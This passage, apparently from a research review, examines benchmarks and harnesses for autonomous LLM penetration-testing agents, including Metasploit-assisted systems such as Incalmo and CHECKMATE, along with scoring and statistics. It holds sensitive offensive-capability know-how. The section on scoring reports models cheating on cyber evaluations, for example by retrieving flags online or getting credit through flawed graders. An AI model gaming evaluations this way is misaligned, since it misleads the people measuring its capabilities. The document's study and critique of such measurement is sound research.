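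The highest score for whole tasks in these studies is 72.7%, or 24 of the 33. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieved it with an agent that rewrites its own harness. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the log, diagnoses what went wrong and produces several altered versions of the agent, with new instructions, new notes on technique or a different way of filtering tool output. The most promising versions try the same target again and become the basis for further versions, up to a total of 16 attempts.

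| Agent, with the model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPenBench's autonomous agent, GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 21% |
| AutoPenBench's autonomous agent, Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 4 | 42.4% |
| Plain agent, Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 1 | 52.5% |
| Plain agent, Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | 16 | 60.6% |
| CyberEvolver, Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | up to 16 | 72.7% |

Fan and colleagues also ran the plain agent 16 times, so their comparison is fairer than most. Extra attempts raised its success rate from 52.5% to 60.6%, with almost all of the gain in the first four. Revising the harness added another 12 points, or four tasks. With the same model, the plain agent solved more tasks in one attempt than AutoPenBench's own, more elaborate agent did in four, so by 2026 that 2024 harness was limiting what the model could do.

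The 72.7% score combines 22 teaching tasks and 11 CVE tasks. At least two of the 24 solved tasks must be CVE tasks, but the number could be anywhere from two to 11. All four models in the study were also open-source, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models would score.

Fan and colleagues also tested CyberEvolver on *CVE-Bench* (2025), which has 40 web vulnerabilities with severity scores of at least 9.0 out of 10. CVE-Bench also supplies a reference exploit for each task, which designers can use to check that the task works, but it does not select its tasks from Metasploit. With Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver solved 45.0% of the tasks in the one-day setting and 37.5% in the zero-day setting. These lower scores are consistent with packaged exploits making tasks easier, though AutoPenBench's many teaching tasks could also explain the difference. Both scores are still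 well above the rate in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), published two months later, which claims that agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities even with the CVE description.

### Practice machines with published walkthroughs

Other benchmarks use practice machines from collections such as VulnHub and Hack The Box. Players who have beaten one of these machines often publish a walkthrough, a step-by-step account of how they did it. Like a Metasploit module in AutoPenBench, a walkthrough proves that the task has a solution and gives the benchmark designer a list of intermediate steps to score.

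The set that came with PentestGPT, the 2023 prototype that relied on human help, has 13 targets divided into 182 sub-tasks, according to *PentestChain*. AI-Pentest-Benchmark is a separate set of 13 machines, all from VulnHub, and its creators used it to compare GPT-4o with Llama 3.1-405B, as *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) notes.

PentestGPT's targets have 14 sub-tasks each on average, while AutoPenBench's tasks have between seven and eight milestones. Sub-tasks and milestones are defined differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits how people design practice machines. These machines are closer to a real penetration test in that a player usually has to link several weaknesses to get from the network to full control, whereas an AutoPenBench CVE task involves only one.

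Walkthroughs are worse for measuring an agent's progress. Each records one route, and Happe and Cito found that practice machines often have other, undocumented ones. An agent that takes a different route may skip half the listed sub-tasks and still succeed. Walkthroughs also vary in detail, and whoever divides one into sub-tasks has to decide whether a scan followed by a login counts as two steps or five. AutoPenBench's designers had to make the same decision, but they also built the containers and knew what was in them.

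### Thirty vulnerabilities on 300 servers

In June 2026, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a much larger test, with 19 models and 300 servers, in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The group wanted the test to be more realistic than earlier benchmarks. They object that practice platforms cannot check automatically whether an agent has broken in, and that the target usually runs only the vulnerable service, while a real server runs several services, most of them secure.

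They also criticise AutoPenBench for often revealing service names, versions or entry points. Gioacchini and colleagues say the agent starts without such details in all the CVE tasks and most of the teaching tasks. Both may be right about different tasks. The published instructions for the password task, for example, tell the agent which user account to get into.

Luo and colleagues started from all public CVE entries between 2015 and 2025. They kept those in free and open-source software that they could reproduce reliably and that allowed remote code execution on the server. They ended up with 30 CVEs in 25 services. Far more than 30 vulnerabilities from those years meet these three conditions, so the researchers must have narrowed the set further. Five of the 30 are also among AutoPenBench's 11.

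They then built ten servers for each vulnerability. Five ran one non-vulnerable service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other five ran three non-vulnerable services alongside it. They drew the non-vulnerable services at random from a pool of 14 that are common on the internet, and made sure that no two servers had the same combination.

The agent received the server's network address. Its three main tools were Metasploit and two programs for identifying services, and it could not search the web. To succeed, it had to get a working command line on the server within 40 steps or 40 minutes. Each model had three tries at each server, and one success was enough.

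On the servers with one sound service, success ranged from 12.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, to 69.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. With three sound services, the range was 10.7% to 68.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind Gemini, at 68.0% and 66.0% respectively. The researchers had added the extra services for realism, but success was only about 7% higher on the simpler servers. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results are not the current limit.

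The 300 servers contain only 30 different vulnerabilities, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would. An agent that can't exploit a vulnerability will probably fail on all ten servers that have it. Luo and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if the 150 servers in each group were independent, which gives Gemini's 69.3% a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. If attacks on servers with the same vulnerability always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 16 or 17 points. The actual margin is between these two figures, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

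Unlike AutoPenBench, the study did not require a Metasploit module for each CVE, and at least one of the 30, a flaw in the business software Apache OFBiz, had none. The agent had no other way to exploit it, so every model was bound to fail on those ten servers. The researchers attributed 46% of failures to the limits of the tools and 42% to the model's misuse of them. The 46% includes both missing modules and scanners' failures to recognise an application, and there is no separate count of vulnerabilities without a module. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and 69.3% may be closer to it than to 100%.

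Models misused the tools in much the same ways as in 2024. Some ran a quick scan that missed the vulnerable service, then spent the whole attempt on one that was not vulnerable. Some searched Metasploit for a product's name and exact version number and found nothing, because the module's entry gave only the name. Others chose the wrong module for the right service and kept changing its settings instead of trying another module. Models that score well on LiveBench, a general test of language models, used the same tools better. The correlation between the two scores was 0.886 on the simpler servers and 0.830 on the others.

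### Recall and skill

Companies train language models on large parts of the open web, which contains descriptions of famous vulnerabilities and published walkthroughs. When an agent breaks into a well-known target, it may be reasoning from what it observes or repeating a solution from its training data. The risk of repetition is greatest with practice machines, because a model that recognises the machine could in principle recall every step of the attack. Of the 30 CVEs on the Fudan servers, 28 have identifiers from before 2025, and most of the models came out in the second half of 2025.

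However, knowing about a vulnerability is not enough to exploit it. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 9% of AutoPenBench's tasks based on famous CVEs, compared with 27% of its teaching tasks. Its training data surely included many descriptions of Heartbleed and Log4j, but the model often failed to identify the target software or could not get the Metasploit module to work.

Gioacchini and colleagues suggest that the autonomous agent did worst on cryptography because it relies on memory. It solved none of the four cryptography tasks, which are handmade, so their solutions are less likely to be in the training data. This is weak evidence of memorization, because the agent correctly identified the weakness in the encryption and reached 55% of the milestones, more than in most other categories. It failed later, when it had to carry out the attack. In one task it recovered the key but lost the last two characters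 of the flag. Cryptography is also harder to get exactly right, and Kali has no module that carries out these attacks for the agent.

Testing on vulnerabilities published after a model's training data ended is the usual remedy for memorisation, but it works less well than it seems when Metasploit is installed. Luo and colleagues describe a test of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose training data ended in January 2025, on a flaw made public in April 2025 in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The model recognised the service, searched Metasploit for its name and exploited the flaw with the module it found.

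Gemini cannot have remembered the exploit, but it did not have to work it out either, because Metasploit's contributors had already done so. Luo and colleagues correctly call such flaws unknown to the model, but the system as a whole included exploits for them. To test whether the model can manage without a ready-made exploit, a researcher would need to remove the module or use a version of Metasploit that predates the vulnerability.

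A benchmark can separate recall from skill more directly by keeping the flaw but renaming the application, changing the version it reports, or moving it to another port (the numbered channel on which a service listens). The agent's performance should drop if it relies on familiar cues and stay about the same if it understands the target. The Fudan servers vary only the services running alongside the vulnerable one, so they test whether the agent is easily distracted.

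AutoPenBench comes closer with two pairs of network tasks, in which the agent has to find the same kind of service first on its standard port and then on another. The autonomous agent found the remote-login service on both ports, although its scan took about an hour. It did not find the service for managing network devices on either port. The agent with human help found that service on the standard port but not on the other one. This is a single drop in performance on a handful of tasks, and searching more ports is also more work, so the agent may not have failed because it relied on memory.

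In 2026, the security researcher Koyalwar presented a study of how models carry out attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, he found that the agents relied more on recognising patterns than on the methods penetration testers learn, and that many of their failures came from poor execution rather than from a lack of knowledge. This is consistent with the logs from Turin and Shanghai, where models usually knew what to try but then got a search term or a setting wrong.

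## Giving the agent Metasploit or similar tools

A harness can take over the steps that the agents in Turin and Shanghai often got wrong. It can give the model a short list of attacks, fill in the settings and record which machines the attacker controls. This raises scores but makes them harder to interpret, because a break-in then depends on the model's choices, the harness's code and the exploits that Metasploit's contributors wrote. To measure the effect of any one of these, researchers have to change it and hold the other two fixed.

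### Learning which module to run

Before language models, researchers often used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. DeepExploit (2018) connected such a program to Metasploit. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented an open-source network simulator in which these programs can train without touching a real machine.

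In this method, the state describes which hosts exist on the network at a given moment, what software they run and which of them the attacker controls. An action is one step, usually a scan or an exploit module aimed at one host. After each action the learner receives a number called the reward, which is positive for gaining a valuable machine and includes a penalty for each attempt. The learner looks for a policy, or rule for picking an action in each state, that earns the most total reward.

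A hypothetical network has three hosts. The attacker can reach the web server and the mail server from outside, but can reach the database only from the web server. The attacker loses one point for each attempt and earns 20 points for taking the database, which ends the exercise.

| Module | Target | Chance of working | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Web server | 80% | 1.25 |
| B | Mail server | 90% | 1.11 |
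| C | Database | 50% | 2 |

The best policy is to run A until it works and then C until it works, which earns 20 − 1.25 − 2 = 16.75 points on average. An attacker who starts with B because it is the most reliable module earns 15.64, since the mail server does not lead to any other machine.

The learner knows none of this at the start. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects that estimate after every attempt:

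new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Here α sets how much each result changes the learner's estimates. Suppose α is 0.5, all estimates start at zero, and both A and C work the first time. The estimate for A falls to −0.5, because A brought a one-point penalty and led to a state whose estimated value was still zero. The estimate for C rises to 9.5, half of the 19 points it earned. If A works again in the next exercise, it leads to a state now valued at 9.5, so the estimate for A rises to 4. After many exercises it settles near 16.75. The learner now assigns a positive value to attacking the web server, although taking it never earns a reward directly.

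This example has nine possible actions (three modules, each aimed at any of three hosts) and eight combinations of controlled hosts, so the learner needs at most 72 estimates. Metasploit's 2,629 exploits and a network of 40 hosts would give more than 105,000 actions and over a trillion combinations. Researchers therefore use neural networks to approximate the estimates and give the learner far fewer exploits. A real attacker also sees only part of the state and has to use some of its actions to discover the rest. *NASimJax* (2026), a much faster simulator, includes this uncertainty and makes it practical to train for a billion steps on networks of 40 hosts. In its experiments, learners trained on sparsely connected networks did better on new networks, including denser ones.

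In a simulator, an exploit succeeds with a set probability and no attack code runs. PenGym keeps the simulator's list of actions but runs them on virtual machines with real tools. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that simulation makes training faster, while emulation on real systems shows whether the trained agent works. It also notes that these agents have trouble applying what they learned to a different network, and that they have too few actions to carry out a complete penetration test.

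In the formula for a standalone run, c × s × r, training mainly raises s, the chance of selecting the right module, and can't raise c, the share of tasks that have a suitable module. The learner will not write a missing exploit however long it trains, and it cannot try a password from one machine on another unless the designers made that an action. A fair baseline would run the same modules in a fixed or random order, because only the difference between its score and the learner's comes from learning.

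### Same tools, different models

Metasploit adds to what a language model can do but doesn't limit it, because the model can still type any other command. *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with the same harness and a machine that had Metasploit installed. The 14 tasks were set on a small network of Windows and Linux machines. Five were basic, such as writing a file or running a script on the victim's machine. The other nine were more complex and included a ransomware attack and the theft of database passwords.

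The conditions favoured the agent. The researchers preferred tasks for which an existing tool had a matching payload, and they switched off antivirus software. For tasks that come after a break-in, the agent started with a Metasploit session already open on the victim's machine.

Each model tried each task three times. At the least random setting, GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs, GPT-3.5 in six, and two versions of Llama 2 in none. The paper's text gives GPT-4 a perfect score, but the results table shows one failure, on the Log4j task. Since all four models had Metasploit, the gap comes from the models themselves and how well each worked with the harness. The Llama models lacked the knowledge to operate Metasploit and did not follow the harness's format.

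GPT-4's score still depended heavily on its instructions. In the main test, the researchers gave it detailed objectives, which in at least one task named the tool to use. On the ransomware task, GPT-4 succeeded in all three runs with a detailed objective and in none with a general one. With the general objective, it succeeded in all three runs when the harness could look up steps that had worked in earlier tasks. These models are long out of date, but a present-day agent's score can depend on the same kind of help.

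### What sqlmap added on CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* tested GPT-4o in three harnesses on 40 critical web vulnerabilities. One harness was the Illinois group's team of agents, with sqlmap added to its SQL injection specialist's tools. The introduction says the team's best result was 13% of tasks, or about five, within five attempts in the one-day setting. The results section instead gives 13% as the highest zero-day score of any agent and 25% as the highest one-day score.

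Reading data from the application's database, which sqlmap can automate, made up 68% of the team's successes in the zero-day setting and 30% in the one-day setting, but none of the successes of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. The designers credit sqlmap for the difference, though the two harnesses also differ in many other ways. AutoGPT still had the highest success rate over five attempts, so an agent could do well on this benchmark without reading the database.

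One run gives a cleaner comparison because the model and the target stayed the same throughout. The team used sqlmap to confirm a flaw in a billing system. The supervising agent then told the specialist to attack the flaw without sqlmap, and it failed 12 times. When it went back to sqlmap, it extracted the whole database, so the tool made the difference for this vulnerability. But having sqlmap was not enough in general. A third harness, Cy-Agent, tried it on most of the vulnerabilities and had by far the lowest success rate.

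Later scores on CVE-Bench are higher, but they often come from a new model and a new harness together. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PenForge*, solved 12 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day setting. Their system first explores the website, then ranks the likely types of attack and writes instructions for a specialist agent to try the first. If that agent fails, the system creates another for the next type on the list. Huang and colleagues compared it with CVE-Bench's earlier zero-day results:

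| Harness | Model | Success per attempt | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cy-Agent | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Team of agents with sqlmap | GPT-4o | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| PenForge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 30.0% |

PenForge tripled the best earlier score, but this table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harness. PenForge's specialists run on AutoGPT, so the obvious control is plain AutoGPT with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PenForge also looks up security knowledge through an online search service. The vulnerabilities had been public since mid-2024, so once the system had recognised the application, a search could return advice on the exact flaw. PenForge mostly failed in familiar ways, by choosing the wrong tool or by using the right tool with the wrong settings.

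CyberEvolver later did better still on the same tasks, but with yet another model.

### Incalmo's high-level actions

Taking over a network requires many more steps than exploiting one website, and the harness can help more. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 hosts for *Incalmo*. The attacker has to steal data in ten of them and gain full control of key machines in the other 30. One network is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders entered through a web server, found passwords there and used them to steal data from 48 databases.

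The researchers first tried existing systems on ten of the networks, but these systems achieved almost nothing. The best was a plain command line with a prompt they had written with an expert from a leading AI company. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4, it stole some of the data in two networks. In this system's logs with several models, the researchers found that 47% to 90% of its actions had nothing to do with the goal, and that it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant ones incorrectly. It also tended to rerun an exploit for every command it issued on a compromised machine, instead of keeping a session open as Metasploit does, and this became less reliable with each further machine in the chain.

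One of the systems, Caldera, used no language model. This open-source tool from the research organisation MITRE chooses among more than 1,000 ready-made actions using fixed strategies. It captured no target assets and often attacked the machine it was running on. This test was close to running an exploitation framework on its own, but Caldera mainly imitates what an intruder does after the first break-in, so its library may have lacked the exploits needed to break in.

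In Incalmo, the model decides what to do by writing short programs that call five actions. Conventional software with no language model determines how to carry out each action.

| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs scanners to find vulnerable services |
| Move to another host | Finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it |
| Gain higher rights | Does the same on a machine the attacker already controls |
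| Find information | Searches the usual places for data and passwords |
| Take data out | Works out a route to the attacker's machine and copies the data |

The exploits come from Incalmo's own library or, optionally, from Metasploit. Incalmo also keeps a map of the network outside the model's memory, works out possible attack paths from it and maintains the connections to compromised machines.

With Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured at least one target asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the plain command line did so in three. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes per network, and capturing one asset in any trial counted as success. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks, and it captured every asset in nine networks when the five trials are combined. The command line never captured more than 24% of the assets in any network. A successful attack took Incalmo 12 to 54 minutes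 and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

The choice of model mattered little. On the ten-network subset, each of ten models succeeded in six to nine networks. In the Equifax network, the small Haiku 3.5 model took data from 25 databases using Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 got a single file using the command line.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo. Without the map and the attack-path service, the models succeeded in one to five fewer of the ten networks. Without the five high-level actions, no model succeeded in any, even though the models still had the map and 19 low-level actions, including ready-made exploits. The exploits alone therefore do not explain the success in the 37 networks. That success came mostly from software that the researchers wrote to turn a decision such as "move to this host" into a correct series of steps.

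Incalmo's developers also built the test networks, and Incalmo attacks only known vulnerabilities, so its library probably suited the targets well. The networks had no defenders. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model had to scan once from outside and again from a machine inside, and it did not seem to take into account that the second scan could show something new.

### Plain coding agents as the control

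Incalmo's comparison is convincing because both sides used Sonnet 4. Studies of web attacks have often changed the model and the harness at once, as PenForge did. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) set out to measure what a specialised harness adds to an ordinary coding agent, a program that lets a model write code, run it and correct it. The study used a benchmark from the security company XBOW of 104 web applications, each with a hidden flag.

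In the first experiment, three coding agents each went through the whole benchmark twice, using the same model (GPT-5), the same tools and the same limit of $0.75 per task.

| Coding agent | First pass | Second pass | Average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 53.4% | 67 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 50.0% | 65 |

Codex, the best of the three, served as the baseline for comparison with two specialised systems. MAPTA divides the work among agents that plan, attack and check the result. PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory and a method for deciding which line of attack to pursue.

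| Specialised system | Model | Its score | Codex, average pass | Difference | Codex, two passes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The specialised systems did slightly better, but a second pass with Codex overtook both. MAPTA was also cheaper, at about $0.21 per task compared with $0.27. Changing the model made a larger difference than either harness did. Codex averaged 92.3% with GPT-5.5, 25 points more than with GPT-5. The spending limit was higher in the GPT-5.5 test, but the model still solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

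The choice of baseline matters just as much. If Dhakal and colleagues had picked Pi, an equally "plain" agent, MAPTA's lead with the same model would have been 27 points instead of 9.6. A developer can therefore make a new harness look good by comparing it with a weak coding agent.

The figures of 9.6 and 5.2 points are rough. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning those systems. The budgets differed, and about 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs, so the two sides did not attack exactly the same targets. Codex's results also varied between its two passes. It solved 70 tasks in each, but only 59 were the same.

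The researchers also gave Codex extra instructions on how to test for security flaws. They tried two versions, and both lowered its average score and raised its cost. Developers who add such instructions and new tools at the same time may credit both for an improvement that the tools made despite the instructions.

These results make it likely that a plain agent with a 2026 model would do better on Incalmo's networks than Sonnet 4 did in 2025, when it managed three out of 40. They do not show how much better, because each XBOW task is a single web application, while an attack across dozens of hosts requires the agent to keep track of which passwords and routes still work. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 found that when agents failed to move between machines, the cause was usually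 an outdated picture of the network. Incalmo's map addresses that weakness, so it may stay useful for longer than the part of the added layer that corrects commands.

### Metasploit modules inside a planner

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a specialised harness. Its system, CHECKMATE, again treats modules as actions, but it uses explicit rules instead of reinforcement learning's trial and error. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, when a scan identifies a certain web application, every Metasploit module and Nuclei template for that application becomes available. The planner lists the available actions, a language model picks one and an agent carries it out. Fixed rules or a language model then turn the output into facts for the next round.

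Wang and colleagues tested CHECKMATE on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of containers with known vulnerabilities, and it obtained an interactive command line on 88% of them. They report that it improved the success rate by over 20% compared with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and cut time and cost by more than half. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the existing systems they tried.

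CHECKMATE's gain is not comparable with the 5 to 10 points that Dhakal and colleagues found, because the benchmarks use different kinds of targets. Vulhub's are real products with catalogued flaws, for which modules and templates often exist, while XBOW's are mostly purpose-built applications, where a library of exploits for named products helps little. Unlike Claude Code, CHECKMATE also has a planner and a prepared set of tool actions, and either could account for the improvement.

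Claude Code could use any tool in a standard Kali Linux installation, which includes Metasploit, but it often wrote its own scripts instead. In some runs it searched Metasploit for an exploit, then downloaded one from GitHub, and then abandoned that one to write another for a different target. An agent that has Metasploit installed may therefore never use it. The evaluator has to check the logs to see whether the agent ran a module and whether that module gave it access to the target.

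Wang and colleagues also tested each half of their best existing system with a different partner, running Sonnet 4.5 in another agent, OpenInterpreter, and Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness on any target, partly because the agents sometimes stopped to ask a person what to do next. With results like these, it makes no sense to assign a percentage of the score to the model and the rest to the harness, because neither achieved much without the other.

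### Testing with and without the framework

An experiment to isolate the framework's contribution would compare three arms: the agent with Metasploit, the same model and harness without it, and Metasploit alone. All three would have the same tasks, number of attempts and budget. The first score minus the second is what Metasploit adds to the agent, and the first minus the third is what the agent adds to Metasploit.

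The two differences need not add up to the total. Suppose that on 100 tasks the agent with Metasploit solves 60, the agent without it 40, and Metasploit alone 30. Adding Metasploit to the agent gains 20 tasks, and adding the agent to Metasploit gains 30. If 20 tasks are solved by both the agent alone and Metasploit alone, the two solve 50 different tasks between them. At least ten of the 60 were therefore solved only by the combination, perhaps because the agent worked out a setting that the module needed. Researchers can identify these tasks only if they record results for each task.

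The second arm, in which the agent works without Metasploit, is the hardest to set up. Kali Linux comes with a copy of ExploitDB, so removing Metasploit leaves many of the same attacks on the machine, and an agent with internet access can download others. The researchers would have to remove those too and block the web, but they can't remove what the model remembers from training. They should also report costs, because an agent that has to write its own exploit may succeed but spend several times as much. Tasks for which Metasploit has no exploit module provide a check. If the agent also does much better with Metasploit on those, either the scanning modules are helping or the difference is chance.

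The existing comparisons cover only parts of this design. Xu and colleagues changed the model and kept Metasploit. Dhakal and colleagues gave every coding agent the same Kali tools, so they measured the effects of the harness and model but not of the tools. The billing-system attack in CVE-Bench provides an unplanned comparison of work with and without sqlmap, but on only one vulnerability.

Singer and colleagues came closest, in a small test on three of their networks. They replaced Incalmo's conventional software with language-model agents that had to work out the commands themselves. When Sonnet 3.5 took over all five actions, it failed in all three networks. When it took over only the movement between hosts, for which Incalmo normally looks up and runs an exploit, the attack still succeeded in all three. The model may have found ready-made exploits on its own, so the test does not show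 whether it could succeed without them. But the result suggests that Incalmo's automatic exploit lookup was not essential in those networks, as long as conventional software handled the other four actions.

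## How attack runs are scored and compared

To compare an agent against Metasploit, or to compare an agent's results with and without Metasploit, researchers must first decide which attacks worked. They usually check whether the agent retrieved a secret string, have a program check whether the target changed, or ask a person to judge. All three methods can count an attack that never happened as a success.

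### Deciding whether an attack worked

A secret string, or flag, is the simplest evidence that an attack worked. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which covers tests from 2025, describes flags as unambiguous proof that an exploit succeeded. The company also had an experienced penetration tester solve every task before the models tried, to make sure the tasks were fair.

But a flag shows only that the agent has the string, which it can get without carrying out the attack. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the logs of past tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had found the answer online. CAISI identified three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3 model. Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes.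 *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests. AISI staff read the logs by hand before they publish a score.

One remedy is to change the flag every time. In *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026), the harness plants a new random 32-character flag whenever it builds a target. It counts a success only if that string appears in a response that one of the agent's tools received, regardless of what the agent claims. A flag that the agent remembers or finds online will not match, and the chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

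With this check, Mako obtained the flag from all 104 of XBOW's web applications. The flags are probably genuine, but the score doesn't measure how well Mako would do on new targets. When Mako failed on an application, it diagnosed the failure, built or improved a tool and tried again. By the end, about 50 of its 180 tools were new or improved, and Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some contain knowledge of particular applications. They work for the company that sells Mako and have not released its code. A fresh flag also doesn't stop an agent from following a memorised walkthrough, since the same steps lead to the new flag.

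CVE-Bench scores attacks with a program that checks the state of the target. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found faults in two of these checks. One check was for a type of SQL injection in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delays. It looked only for a pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. This raised measured success by 32.5 percentage points. Another check recorded whether the web application had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% when the researchers fixed this.

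Hamin and Edelman found a third problem in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In at least 4.8% of runs, the model got credit for crashing the server with a generic overload attack that had nothing to do with the CVE.

CVE-Bench's developers have since repaired the checks. They also made one stricter, as Fan and colleagues note, so the agent now has to run code on the server, not just upload a file to it. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, compared with 8% per attempt for the best agent in the original zero-day test. The newer model is surely much better, but the 90% may be too high because OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and version 1.0, which predates the repairs.

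A person scoring a run by hand can notice things that a program misses, such as the agent exploiting a different flaw from the intended one. Fang and colleagues judged GPT-4's attacks this way in the Illinois studies. But nobody else can repeat the judgement without the logs and the criteria, and researchers who judge their own agent may favour the result they hope for. Logs can also mislead a hurried reader, because an attack script may run without errors and print a success message without having exploited anything. For this reason, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) treats such a message as weaker evidence than a reproduced CVE.

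Designers can test any scoring check before using it to evaluate agents. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver known to complete the task, and a Metasploit module can serve as one. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, but Zhu and colleagues found that one passed 38% of the tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

### Several attempts at the same task

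If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. In the Illinois one-day test, GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of its attempts. The formula therefore predicts a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while Fang and colleagues measured 86.7%.

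The gap probably arose because the tasks were not equally hard. Extra attempts don't help on a task the agent cannot solve, and they help little on one it nearly always solves. Suppose GPT-4 had no chance on the two targets it never exploited. All 30 successes in its 75 attempts would then come from the 65 attempts on the other 13 tasks, a rate of 46%. The formula gives 95% for those 13 and 83% for all 15, below the measured 86.7%. However, the gap between 92% and 86.7% is less than one task and could also be due to chance. Even if all 15 tasks had been equally hard, GPT-4 would have failed on two or more about a third of the time.

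Fan and colleagues' plain agent, a clearer case, solved 52.5% of AutoPenBench's tasks in one attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve over 99.9% in 16 attempts, but it solved 60.6%. On most tasks, the agent evidently either usually succeeded or almost never did. An average success rate of 40% per attempt is compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 40% to 92%, so researchers have to measure pass@k rather than calculate it from the average.

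A program that does the same thing every time gains nothing from a second run, so its pass@1 and pass@5 are equal. If it solved about half of the 15 tasks, it would beat GPT-4's pass@1 of 40% but fall short of its pass@5 of 86.7%. Pass@1 is the right comparison when an attacker will get only one try, perhaps because a failed attack would crash the target or alert its defenders. Pass@5 is more suitable for judging whether an attacker with time to retry would eventually get in.

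Metasploit can also gain from extra attempts, because some exploits work only part of the time and its rules could allow a different module or setting on each attempt. Researchers can also report how many tasks an agent solves on every attempt, as Singer and colleagues did for Incalmo. That number is more useful than pass@5 to someone who needs a dependable tool.

### What 15 tasks can show

A score on a few tasks is a rough estimate of the success rate on similar tasks. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how rough. For a measured share s of n tasks, its limits are

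(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When nothing succeeds, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the CVE description, 13 of 15 | 86.7% | 62% to 96% |
| GPT-4 without it, 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 1% to 30% |
| Metasploit, if run on all 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| Metasploit, if run on 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |
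| Metasploit, if run on 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |

The last two rows matter because Fang and colleagues did not say how many of the targets they ran Metasploit on. The fewer they tried, the less we can conclude from its zero successes. If they tried only three, a tool that works on half of such targets could still have failed on all of them.

If Metasploit ran on most of the targets, chance still cannot explain the difference between 13 successes and none. A larger sample of the same kind would not make the comparison fairer. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, assuming the tasks are a random sample, and adding a hundred more vulnerabilities without a module would only narrow it around zero.

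Luck matters more when two methods have similar scores. If both attack the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't help show which is better. If an agent solves nine of 15 tasks, and Metasploit solves six of those nine and no others, the agent leads by 20 percentage points, but the whole lead comes from three tasks. If the two methods were equally good, the same method would solve all three such tasks a quarter of the time.

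### How researchers have measured agents

Happe and Cito looked at how the field handles these choices. They reviewed 19 papers, published between July 2023 and early 2025, that describe 18 prototypes. Each paper had to include a working attack agent and a test on a documented testbed. They found the papers by searching earlier surveys and then following references.

The testbeds had between one and 200 tasks. The median was 15, the same number as in the Illinois one-day test. Ten papers introduced a new testbed and seven reused existing exercises. Nearly all the targets were single machines, and none of the testbeds had an active defender.

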